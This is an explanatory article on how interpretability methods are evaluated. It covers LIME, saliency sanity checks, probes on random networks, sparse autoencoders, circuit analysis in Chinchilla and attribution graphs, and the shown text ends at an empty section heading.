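# Testing interpretability methods by scale, completeness and usefulness for repairing models

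## Interpretability methods and the three tests put to them

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain why AI models behave as they do. Developers mostly judge a model by its outputs, for example by the share of test questions it gets right. A good score does not show how the model reached its answers, and a model can reach right answers in a way that fails when conditions change. Interpretability methods produce explanations, which are claims about what inside a model causes its behaviour. Researchers test these methods in three ways. They check whether a method still works on a large model, whether its explanation covers all of the behaviour, and whether it helps someone find and repair a fault.

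A small image classifier can illustrate all three tests. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

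### Weights, activations and layers

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using coefficients called weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the new list to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers that the layers compute are called activations, and they change with the input. A neuron is a single position in a layer's list.

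To build the wolf classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues fed photographs into Inception, an image network Google had already trained, and took the activations from one of its early layers. They then trained a logistic regression on those activations. The regression multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability of "wolf". Large language models also consist of layers, weights and activations, on a far greater scale. They take in text and output a probability for each possible next fragment of text.

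A layer's activations are a list of numbers, so one can picture them as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across many neurons. Several of the methods below look for features, which are directions that stand for something a person can name, such as snow.

### The main families of method

An attribution map marks the parts of an input that pushed the model towards its output. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, needs only a photograph and the ability to run the classifier. It divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and records the probability of "wolf" for each copy. It then fits a linear formula *g* that predicts this probability from the visible patches, with a cap on how many patches the formula may use. The fit minimises the sum,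 over all copies *z*, of π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))², where *f*(*z*) is the classifier's output, *z*′ is a list of ones for visible patches and zeros for grey ones, and π(*z*) is a weight that shrinks as the copy differs more from the original. The patches with large positive coefficients make up the map. Another kind of map uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Lipton (2016) cautioned in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that such a map is strictly local and may look very different after a single pixel is moved.

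Feature visualisation produces a picture of what activates a chosen neuron or direction inside a model. An optimiser adjusts the pixels of an image step by step to raise that activation. Because the method does not depend on a collection of photographs, it can reveal things that nobody thought to include in one. The pictures need interpreting, though. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works, cites an experiment in which ordinary photographs that strongly activate a neuron were more useful than synthetic pictures for predicting how it would respond.

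A probe is a small classifier that detects a property from a model's activations. The researcher collects examples with and without the property, records a layer's activations for each, and trains the probe to separate them. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the layer carries information about the property. Räuker and colleagues point out that this does not show that the model uses the information, and that a failed probe may have been too weak to find it. A probe can also learn the wrong property if two properties occur together in its training examples. This happened to the wolf classifier, which is built like a probe, as a logistic regression on another network's activations. It learned to detect snow instead of wolves because the two appeared together in its training examples.

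Circuit analysis aims to identify which parts of a model produce a particular behaviour. The researcher chooses a behaviour and a set of inputs that bring it out, then looks for a circuit, a subset of the model's parts and connections said to carry out that behaviour. The evidence comes from intervening on the model. Ablation replaces a part's contribution with zero or an average to see what changes. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. With the wolf classifier, one could run the model on an image of a husky on grass and another of the same husky on snow, copy some of the activations from the snow run into the grass run, and see whether the output flips to "wolf". If it does, the snow affects the output through those activations. In 2022 Räuker and colleagues found that many of the successes of circuit analysis involved toy models and required intensive work by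 experts.

Many single neurons react to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to address this. An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which the SAE reconstructs a list of *N* activations through a hidden layer of more than *N* features, most of which stay inactive for any one input. The features have no labels, so a person or another model has to look at the inputs that activate each one and propose what it stands for.

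Steering adds a direction to a model's activations, or subtracts one, while the model runs. The direction may come from an SAE, or from the difference between average activations on two sets of inputs, such as photographs with and without snow. If subtracting the "snow" direction lowers the probability of "wolf", that is evidence that the classifier relies on snow. Steering can therefore test an explanation, and may also repair the model. Lee and colleagues note that its effect can vary widely between inputs, and that on some inputs it fails or has unintended consequences.

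### Three questions about the snow

Suppose a LIME attribution map has shown an engineer that a wolf classifier relies on snow. The same method could in principle work on a model a thousand times larger, because LIME never looks inside the classifier. The time it takes depends on the number of altered copies of the image and how long the model needs for each. Ribeiro and colleagues report that explaining one prediction took under 3 seconds for a random forest and around 10 minutes for Inception, a much more complex kind of classifier. If each run of Inception took a thousand times longer, the same map would need about a week. More hardware would shorten the wait, but somebody also has to read and check the explanations, and human attention is harder to increase. A large language model does an enormous variety of things, whereas the wolf classifier only decides between two animals. Some techniques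 also fail long before time becomes the obstacle. Räuker and colleagues give the example of capsule networks, which were meant to be easier to interpret. They did very well on small images of handwritten digits but had not become competitive on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

Snow does not seem to be the whole explanation, since a light background at the bottom of the picture had the same effect in the 60 photographs. Each map also describes the classifier's behaviour only near one photograph, and Ribeiro and colleagues stress that an explanation can be accurate there without being accurate in general. The method is further limited because it can explain a prediction only by pointing to patches of the image. They give the example of a hypothetical model that labels any sepia-toned photograph "retro". No set of patches can express that rule, because the tone covers the entire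 picture.

One can test the snow explanation in two ways. The first is to grey out everything except the snow and see whether the classifier still outputs "wolf". This tests faithfulness, the degree to which the parts named in an explanation reproduce the behaviour by themselves. The second is to grey out only the snow. If the classifier still outputs "wolf", something else contributes, so the explanation is incomplete. Completeness is the degree to which an explanation includes everything that matters. Researchers have formulas for both faithfulness and completeness when the parts are inside the model.

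Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people would notice that the classifier relied on snow, but not whether knowing this would let an engineer fix the classifier. They showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight of the predictions were correct, but the classifier had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky on snow for a wolf. At this point, 10 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After they saw the same photographs with attribution maps, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

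That is a large shift for a small group, but part of it may come from the second look itself, because the same students answered both times and no comparison group looked again without the maps. Nearly half had already suspected the snow from the photographs alone. Looking at the mistakes is a baseline, a simpler method that an interpretability method must beat. The experiment ended with the diagnosis, and nobody repaired the wolf classifier.

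### Where the demand for tests came from

When Lipton reviewed the field in 2016, "interpretability" had no agreed meaning. Some researchers meant transparency, in the sense that a person could step through the entire model, make sense of each part, or predict how its training would turn out. Others meant an explanation produced after the fact, such as an attribution map or a sentence of justification. These explanations may reveal little about how the model works. Lipton asked researchers who offer them to state a clear objective and show evidence of meeting it. He warned that methods tuned to satisfy people could produce plausible but misleading explanations.

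In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers still judged interpretability largely by "you'll know it when you see it", and they proposed three levels of evaluation.

- Application-grounded evaluation uses real users and real tasks. Doctors make diagnoses with the help of explanations, for instance, and the researcher measures whether they catch more errors. Explanations written by people serve as a baseline.
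- Human-grounded evaluation uses people on simplified tasks. A volunteer might see an explanation and an input and have to predict the model's output, or say what would have to change for the output to be different.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. It scores a stand-in for quality, such as how few terms an explanation contains, and makes most sense after experiments with people have shown that the stand-in means something.

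"Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" proposes that a claim should match the type of evaluation behind it. By this rule, the students' verdict on the wolf classifier is human-grounded evidence. It supports the claim that maps help people spot a suspicious background, but doesn't show that maps help engineers build safer products.

Räuker and colleagues called the state of interpretability research "largely unproductive" and argued that its tools should be judged by whether they help engineers diagnose and debug models. They treated an explanation as a hypothesis to be tested. In their view, the weakest evaluation is to look at a picture of what excites a neuron and conclude that the neuron detects dogs. A better one is to predict that the neuron will respond more to photographs with dogs than to others, and then check. The best is to do something useful with the explanation,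 such as constructing inputs that make the model fail or editing the network so that its behaviour changes as predicted. They also asked researchers to try methods on large models and on randomly chosen tasks, since papers tended to present their most successful cases. As a benchmark they favoured planted faults, where someone deliberately puts a defect into a model and the method has to help a person find it.

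The emphasis on usefulness has since grown. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the company's move from ambitious reverse-engineering towards work that measures progress on practical stand-in tasks. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) want interpretability methods to outperform prompting and fine-tuning.

### The steps of a repair

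"Useful for fixing models" covers several jobs, because an engineer has to detect that something is wrong, locate what produces it, change the model, and check the result. *Reveal to Revise* (2023) turns much the same sequence into an algorithm for image classifiers. The engineer first searches for outliers among the explanations, or for concepts that look suspicious. The engineer then labels the images that contain the unwanted cue, finds a direction in the activations that represents it, and locates the cue within each image. After correcting the model, the engineer tests it on images with the cue deliberately included, to see how much the model still relies on it. The cycle repeats until the search finds no further weakness.

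A method can succeed at one step and be no help with the next. LIME detects the wolf classifier's reliance on snow and locates the snow in the photograph, but it doesn't locate that reliance inside the model. An engineer who wants to subtract a snow direction needs another method to find one. An engineer who traces the problem to the training photographs can collect wolves on grass and huskies in snow without examining the model's internals. Either repair needs to be tested on photographs in which the background doesn't predict the animal, and checked for unintended changes in behaviour. For example, if the snow direction also carries information about white fur, removing it could make the classifier worse at recognising pale animals.

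Lee and colleagues likewise treat repairing a known failure and detecting an unseen one as separate uses of interpretability. Repair needs a causal claim that an experiment could prove wrong, while detection needs a method that finds the same mechanism when someone repeats the analysis.

Ribeiro and colleagues carried one repair through all four steps, on a text classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the "Atheism" class. Over three rounds, crowd workers with no machine learning expertise marked words for deletion, and the researchers retrained the classifier without those words. The workers spent just under 11 minutes per finished classifier, and accuracy rose on a separate collection of 819 web pages per class that the workers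 had never seen.

On messages from the original newsgroups, the faulty classifier scored 94.0% and a version the researchers had cleaned by hand scored 88.6%. On the fresh web pages, the faulty classifier scored 57.3% and the cleaned one scored 69.0%. An engineer who checked the repair only on the original kind of data would have concluded that it had made the classifier worse. The repair was unusually easy because the classifier's inputs were words, and anyone could delete a word from the list. But a fault in a large language model may involve many unlabeled weights and activations.

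## Why a convincing explanation can still be wrong

Ribeiro and colleagues could tell that their maps of the wolf classifier were right because they had picked the training photographs and knew about the snow. Engineers studying other models seldom have that advantage. If a map covers the animal in a photograph, they may accept it because it matches what they expected. But a map can cover the animal because it is the most conspicuous thing in the picture, whether or not the model relies on it.

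### Scrambling the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents a test for this problem. A saliency map is an attribution map. A network's weights hold what it has learned, so destroying them should change any map that explains the network. The test has four steps.

1. Compute the map of a photograph with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers, and compute the map again.
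3. Continue downwards until the whole network is random. For Inception v3, this took 17 stages.
4. Compare each new map with the original, by eye and with similarity scores. One score, the rank correlation, orders the pixels of each map by importance and measures how well the two orders agree.

Gradient maps changed, as they should. For the simple model *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the gradient is (*w*₁, *w*₂), so new weights always give a new map. The maps also changed for GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to mark broad regions.

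Guided Backprop computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network. Its maps hardly changed on any network or dataset when the weights were randomised, and neither did those of Guided GradCAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop's map by GradCAM's. A network with random weights cannot recognise a bird, yet Guided Backprop produced much the same picture of the bird for it. The map therefore can't help an engineer debug the network, because it would look much the same whatever the network had learned. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which uses no model, produces very similar pictures.

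In the maps from Integrated Gradients and a simpler method, gradient times input, the outline of the bird stayed visible after several stages of scrambling. The rank correlation also stayed high when it ignored the signs of the values, but fell to zero almost immediately when it included them. The maps still looked convincing, even though they no longer carried reliable information about whether a pixel counted for or against the answer. Both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel values, so the photograph shows through even when the gradient is noise.

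In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network can only guess on new images. Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the network's answer.

Later studies qualified these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond to scrambling, but found that one result depended on how the researchers drew the random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome also depends on the images. When pictures contained more than one object and only one determined the label, both the plain gradient and Guided Backprop highlighted the right object, and their maps looked different from those of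 a random network. Guided Backprop's maps can therefore reflect what a network has learned, but when a picture has a single prominent object, a viewer can't tell from the map whether the network has learned anything.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional content of the photographs. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tests each one. If one test in twenty succeeds by chance, testing them all will produce many false positives, and the analysis did not include a correction for this.

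Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability research has the same problem in a worse form. They replaced all the weights of BERT, a language model from 2018, with random numbers, then gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some patterns in the activations still correlated "significantly" with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. The usual statistical correction removes the correlations, but it doesn't resolve harder cases they collect from other studies, in which probes, SAEs and circuit searches all produce plausible results on random networks. Causal methods can fail in the same way. Causal abstraction, for example, matches a model's activations to the steps of a proposed algorithm, and Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that existing versions can generally find such a match in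 a random network.

The evidence on SAEs is the most detailed. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the activations of copies with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each SAE, and another language model wrote a description of each feature. To score a description, a model classified whether the words marked in a set of passages matched the description.

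In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the random and trained versions overlapped. The scores separated the two versions better in smaller models, which is discouraging because researchers want to use the measure on large ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control condition that represented each word with a new list of random numbers every time it occurred.

A likely reason is that random layers still preserve which word came in. An SAE can then find a feature that activates on one word, and the description of that feature will be accurate even though the network didn't learn anything to produce it. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to activate on one or a few words, whereas those from trained networks became less tied to single words in later layers. They conclude only that a high average score doesn't prove that SAEs have found something the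 model learned, not that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE instead. One version fixed the dictionary's directions at random values, another let them turn by up to 37 degrees from a random start, and a third fixed the patterns that activate each feature. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for the quality of their descriptions, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when single features had to detect known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 when the features were used to make targeted edits. The rest of each restricted SAE still learned from data. Even so, if the usual scores measured whether an SAE had found the right directions, the gaps should have been much larger.

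Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen themselves, some far more common than others. Four SAE designs each reproduced 71% of the variation in these activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth recovered 43%, mainly the most common ones.

### When several explanations fit

An explanation can pass all these checks and still be one of several that fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues give a minimal example. A network receives an input *X* of 0 or 1. Two internal parts, *A* and *B*, each copy *X*, and the network outputs 1 if either part is 1. A researcher who ablates *B* by setting it to 0 finds that the output still equals *X*, and concludes that *A* is the circuit. Another researcher ablates *A* and concludes that *B* is the circuit. Either part alone reproduces the behaviour perfectly, and so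 do both together. A preference for small circuits can't decide between *A* and *B*, because they are interchangeable.

Statisticians call a question non-identifiable when the available data cannot single out one answer. Here, a further experiment can settle the question. Forcing *A* to 1 while the input is 0 makes the network output 1, but the researcher who believes that only *B* matters would have predicted 0. The same experiment on *B* refutes the view that only *A* matters, so only the circuit with both parts fits the results.

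In a large network, nobody knows in advance which experiments will distinguish between candidate explanations, because backup pathways may be active on only some inputs. Probes, attribution maps and SAEs have a related problem, since many different formulas can fit the same recorded data. Méloux and colleagues recommend limiting the complexity of these formulas and, for circuits, using more varied interventions.

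### Treating an explanation as an estimate

Their broader proposal is to handle an explanation like any other statistical estimate. The researcher first states which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. The quality of an explanation *e* is then its average error,

*L*(*e*) = E[ *D*( *q*(model), *q*(*e*) ) ],

where *q* is a question drawn from the chosen set, such as "what would the output be if this activation were zero?", and *D* measures the distance between the model's actual answer and the answer that follows from the explanation. If several explanations tie for the lowest error, the researcher should report all of them. The researcher should also report how much the result varies with the data and the settings of the method.

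The explanation then has to score better than random alternatives. The researcher applies the same method to *B* networks with scrambled weights and counts how many (*k*) score at least as well as the real network. The p-value is (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1), so if none of 100 scrambled networks scores as well, the p-value is about 0.01.

Méloux and colleagues tried this on three probing tasks.

- Probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but at no layer could the test distinguish them from probes on random networks.
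- Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, passed only in the middle layers.
- Probes for the latitude and longitude of place names, on a small Pythia model, already explained about 45% of the variation before the first layer had done anything. The trained model's final layers were nevertheless clearly better than random ones.

BERT may still encode sentiment despite this result. Much of the information about sentiment is in the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers, so if we only compare BERT with guessing, we credit it with information that was already in its input.

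The demonstration covers only probes. The random-network test also gives no basis for choosing between *A* and *B* in the example above, and Méloux and colleagues call removing dead salmons a low bar. They argue that an explanation still needs such a test even if it seems to help people, because a measure of usefulness can also produce dead salmons unless it includes a suitable comparison.

### What people do with the maps

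Some user studies include that comparison. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) had three professional fraud analysts perform a real task from an online retailer. The analysts approved, declined or escalated 500 past transactions in each of seven conditions. In three conditions, they saw the six factors that had most influenced the model's fraud score, according to one of three attribution methods (LIME, TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter). Two more conditions were placebos, one with randomly chosen factors and one with irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address. The main measure was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions.

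| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and fraud score | 8.9% | 51 |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 |
| Data, score and random factors | 9.0% | 56 |
| Data, score and irrelevant factors | 9.7% | 62 |

The score made the analysts faster. None of the explanations significantly changed the losses, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts down. The analysts said they were sure of their decision over 10 percentage points more often with real explanations than with the score alone. An earlier study with the same three people had reported better accuracy with explanations, but half of its transactions were fraudulent, against 15% in reality, and it counted every mistake equally, regardless of the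 money involved. The newer study also has a weakness, because the analysts saw TreeSHAP first and the placebos last, by which time they may have learned to ignore unhelpful material.

People misjudged the value of explanations more seriously in a preregistered experiment in *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The 271 online participants read a summary and chose which of three news articles it came from, with the help of a model's similarity scores. This task stood in for peer review, where an editor matches a submitted paper to a suitable reviewer. On the hard questions, the highest-scoring article was correct only a third of the time.

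Some participants also saw words highlighted by SHAP, an attribution method related to TreeSHAP. Most of them found the highlights helpful, but they were less accurate than participants who saw only the scores. Highlights that the researchers designed for the task, which marked passages similar to the summary, made people faster and more accurate. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) shows one case where SHAP did not clearly highlight the detail about rising river levels, which was the only one that distinguished the right article from the others.

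Model developers might benefit more from explanations than people who only use a model's output. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested this on people with machine learning experience in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*. In one task, participants compared two classifiers that were supposed to detect trains and buses, one of which had mistakenly been trained on photographs of cars, vans and trucks. After seeing 32 examples, they judged which classifier was more likely to be right on each of 12 images. In the other task, they predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a classifier's answer.

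Participants without maps were right 67.8% of the time in the first task and 56.9% in the second. GradCAM and SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of an image, did not significantly improve accuracy. Neither did an artificial ideal map, whose pattern the researchers designed to nearly reveal the answer. People who had this map throughout scored 75.6% and 68.1%. The margins of error were about ten percentage points either way, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Participants' descriptions suggest that maps can also distract. In the blurring task, 83.3% of those without maps noticed that the classifier's negative answers never changed, compared with 12.5% of those with GradCAM or SmoothGrad.

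The best evidence in favour of maps comes from another study involving wolves and huskies. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people online and measured whether maps taught them to predict a classifier's answers, right or wrong. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers on seven new images without maps. Each person saw only one kind of map or none, unlike the students in the study by Ribeiro and colleagues. A control group saw maps that marked visually striking areas and had nothing to do with the classifier.

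The usefulness score is people's accuracy after training with maps divided by their accuracy after training without them. On a classifier that relied on the background to tell wolves from huskies, GradCAM scored 1.34. After the last session, people trained with GradCAM correctly predicted 84.1% of the classifier's answers, compared with 62.9% for people trained without maps. The control maps scored 0.95, so having something extra to look at doesn't explain the gain. Maps also helped people learn how a classifier distinguished two families of leaves, though the best methods scored only 1.13. On a third classifier, which often confused kit foxes with red foxes, no method helped.

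A common automatic test of maps deletes the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how far the model's score falls. Colin and colleagues found that this test did not predict which maps would help people, and that a better predictor was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. If a map highlights the background, a person can see that the background is snow, but if it highlights the ears of both foxes, the person still doesn't know which property of the ears matters. This may also be why maps helped participants so little when they chose between two vehicle detectors, since both detectors could respond to the same part of a picture. This explanation is tentative because all the failures in Colin and colleagues' study come from one pair of fox species.

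## Scale: the cost of explaining a larger model and the share left unexplained

The volunteers in these experiments studied classifiers that chose between a few answers. A large language model has more parts to name, and explaining it takes more computing time and more human reading. Some methods also require training a second network on the model's activations. The behaviour to be explained is also more complicated. Early studies explained how a model picked one word, but models now reason at length, use software tools and work as agents on tasks with many steps. A method that can handle one of these increases may not be able to handle the others.

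### A multiple-choice circuit in Chinchilla

Until 2023, researchers mostly traced circuits in small models. A well-known study of grammar used a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied existing tools to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many.

Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions. The prompt lists four answers labelled A to D, and the model has to output the letter of the correct one. Chinchilla scored 68% on this task, while a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 26%, about what guessing would give. Explaining the ability therefore requires working on the large model. They examined only how Chinchilla gets from the correct answer to its letter, not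 how it knows which answer is correct.

Each of Chinchilla's 80 layers has 64 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. All these parts add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. From that total, the model computes a score for every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Because the contributions add up, a single run shows how much each part directly changed the scores:

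Δ = (1/*r*) · *W* · *f*,

where *f* is the part's output, *W* is the matrix that turns outputs into token scores, and *r* is a scaling factor that the researchers hold fixed. The calculation covers all 5,200 heads and MLPs at once, so it stays cheap in a large model.

Averaged over 128 questions, 45 of Chinchilla's parts supplied 80% of the positive effect on the correct letter. When Lieberum and colleagues copied the activations of all 45 from a run on one question into a run on another, Chinchilla mostly gave the letter that was correct for the first question. The tools developed on small models had found the final steps of the circuit, but single parts were harder to understand. The two parts with the largest direct effect mattered much less when the researchers patched them one at a time, and they had no satisfying explanation for this. Later parts of the model may compensate for the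 change.

The researchers next asked what information the most important heads use. An attention head computes a list of numbers at the current position, called a query, and compares it with a similar list, called a key, at each earlier position. It copies most from the positions where the two match. In Chinchilla, one group of heads brings information about the correct answer's text to the end of the prompt. The "correct letter" heads use this information to find the matching label and raise that letter's score. Lieberum and colleagues could compress the queries and keys of these heads to three dimensions without hurting their performance, which suggested that the heads compare something simple, such as "second item in the list".

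If that were the whole explanation, the compressed heads should work just as well with other labels. When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the heads recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. Changing the punctuation between the answers made no significant difference. The heads apparently respond partly to a position in a list and partly to the letters A to D. The obstacle here was an incomplete explanation of what the heads compare, not a lack of computing power, and tests on ordinary questions alone would not have revealed the gap.

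### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

Lieberum and colleagues treated each MLP as one part, although it contains thousands of neurons. SAEs were meant to supply smaller and more meaningful parts. Anthropic researchers had proposed in the Transformer Circuits Thread that a network can represent more features than it has neurons, as long as only a few features matter for any one input. This idea, called superposition, would explain why single neurons respond to unrelated things and why an SAE's dictionary needs more entries than there are neurons.

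An SAE takes a list of activations *x* from one place in the model and performs two steps:

*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

The first step computes the strength *f* of every feature in the dictionary. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so a feature is either inactive or active to some degree. The second step adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength, to produce the reconstruction *x̂*. Training adjusts the matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂ and the constants *b*₁ and *b*₂ over many examples, in order to minimise

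‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ · Σ|*fᵢ*|.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on feature strengths that pushes most of them to zero. A small λ lets the SAE reproduce the activations well but with too many active features for anyone to interpret the result, while a large λ leaves only a few active features and increases the reconstruction error. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *DECODE* that typically fewer than 1% of the features are active for a given input.

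In 2024 two companies trained SAEs on some of the strongest language models of the time. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. The researchers found features for famous landmarks, code errors and many other recognisable things.

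A bigger dictionary didn't bring a proportional gain. About 65% of the features in the largest one never became active on a large sample of text, compared with 2% in the smallest. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features in the largest dictionary for only about 60% of them. If the dictionary lacks features for such common knowledge, it probably lacks them for many rarer things too.

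Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4. They kept the *k* strongest features for each token and set the rest to zero, instead of penalising feature strengths. This fixes the number of active features directly and removes the need to tune λ. Only 7% of their features stayed inactive. However, when they replaced the real activations in GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstruction, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute.

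### Turning lost performance into coverage

The same SAE can look nearly perfect or quite poor, depending on how a researcher reports that loss of performance. Loss is the standard measure of how badly a language model predicts text: the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.00. With the SAE's reconstruction in place, the loss rises to 2.13. With the activations set to zero, the model breaks down and the loss is 10. One common score, "loss recovered", puts the SAE on a scale between these extremes:

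(10 − 2.13) / (10 − 2.00) = 98%.

Suppose that no model could get below a loss of 1.70, because text is partly unpredictable, and that ten times more training compute cuts the remaining gap by 30%. These are round numbers, but they are not far from published scaling curves. The original model's gap is 0.30. A model trained with a tenth of the compute would have a gap of 0.30 / 0.7 = 0.43, and so a loss of 2.13. Using an SAE that recovers 98% of the loss therefore worsens the model's predictions as much as cutting its training compute by 90%. A second SAE with a loss of 2.31 would still recover 96%, but its loss would match that of a model trained with a hundredth of the compute.

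Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, made this argument about the SAEs of the time. He estimated that inserting one of the best into a single layer usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Studying a circuit requires SAEs in several layers at once, which may do further damage. Leo Gao, the first author of the GPT-4 study, agreed that comparing with zeroed activations gives "misleadingly big numbers". Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that it is hard to find the right scaling curve for a model and he usually reports the plain change in loss.

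Neither figure measures how much of the model people understand. A model trained with a tenth of the compute has already learned grammar and common facts, so an SAE could miss most rare features and still keep the loss fairly low. A feature also counts as captured even if nobody can say what it stands for. The test on London boroughs measures coverage more directly, because the researchers knew beforehand what the dictionary should contain, but nobody has such a list for everything in a large model.

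### Attribution graphs and their error terms

An SAE lists the features active at one place in a model, but it doesn't show how they produce the next token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced Anthropic's attribution graphs, which connect features across layers. The graphs rely on transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate a step of computation by predicting an MLP's output from its input. In the paper's version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with these predictions produces a "replacement model" built from features.

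On its own, the replacement model only roughly matches the original. For the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues used for testing, the best replacement chose the same most likely next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. To explain one prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement in two ways. They run the original model on that prompt, record which positions each attention head copied from, and hold those patterns fixed. They also add the difference between each MLP's real output and the predicted one as an error term. With these corrections, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

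A computer can then trace how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the features after it, remove the weak connections and draw the rest as a graph. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas and found features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

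The error terms cover the parts of the calculation that the graph doesn't explain. Each one adds the missing numbers but has no label and no connections leading into it, so a researcher can't trace what caused it. If much of an answer depends on error terms, the exact match between the copy and the original is weak evidence that the graph explains the answer. The graph also doesn't explain why an attention head copied from one position rather than another, because the attention patterns are fixed. Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

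The company estimated that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words. Each graph explains one token, so at two hours per graph, an answer of 1,000 tokens would take a person about a year of full-time work. This does not include the time needed to combine the 1,000 partial explanations into one.

### Larger releases and longer texts

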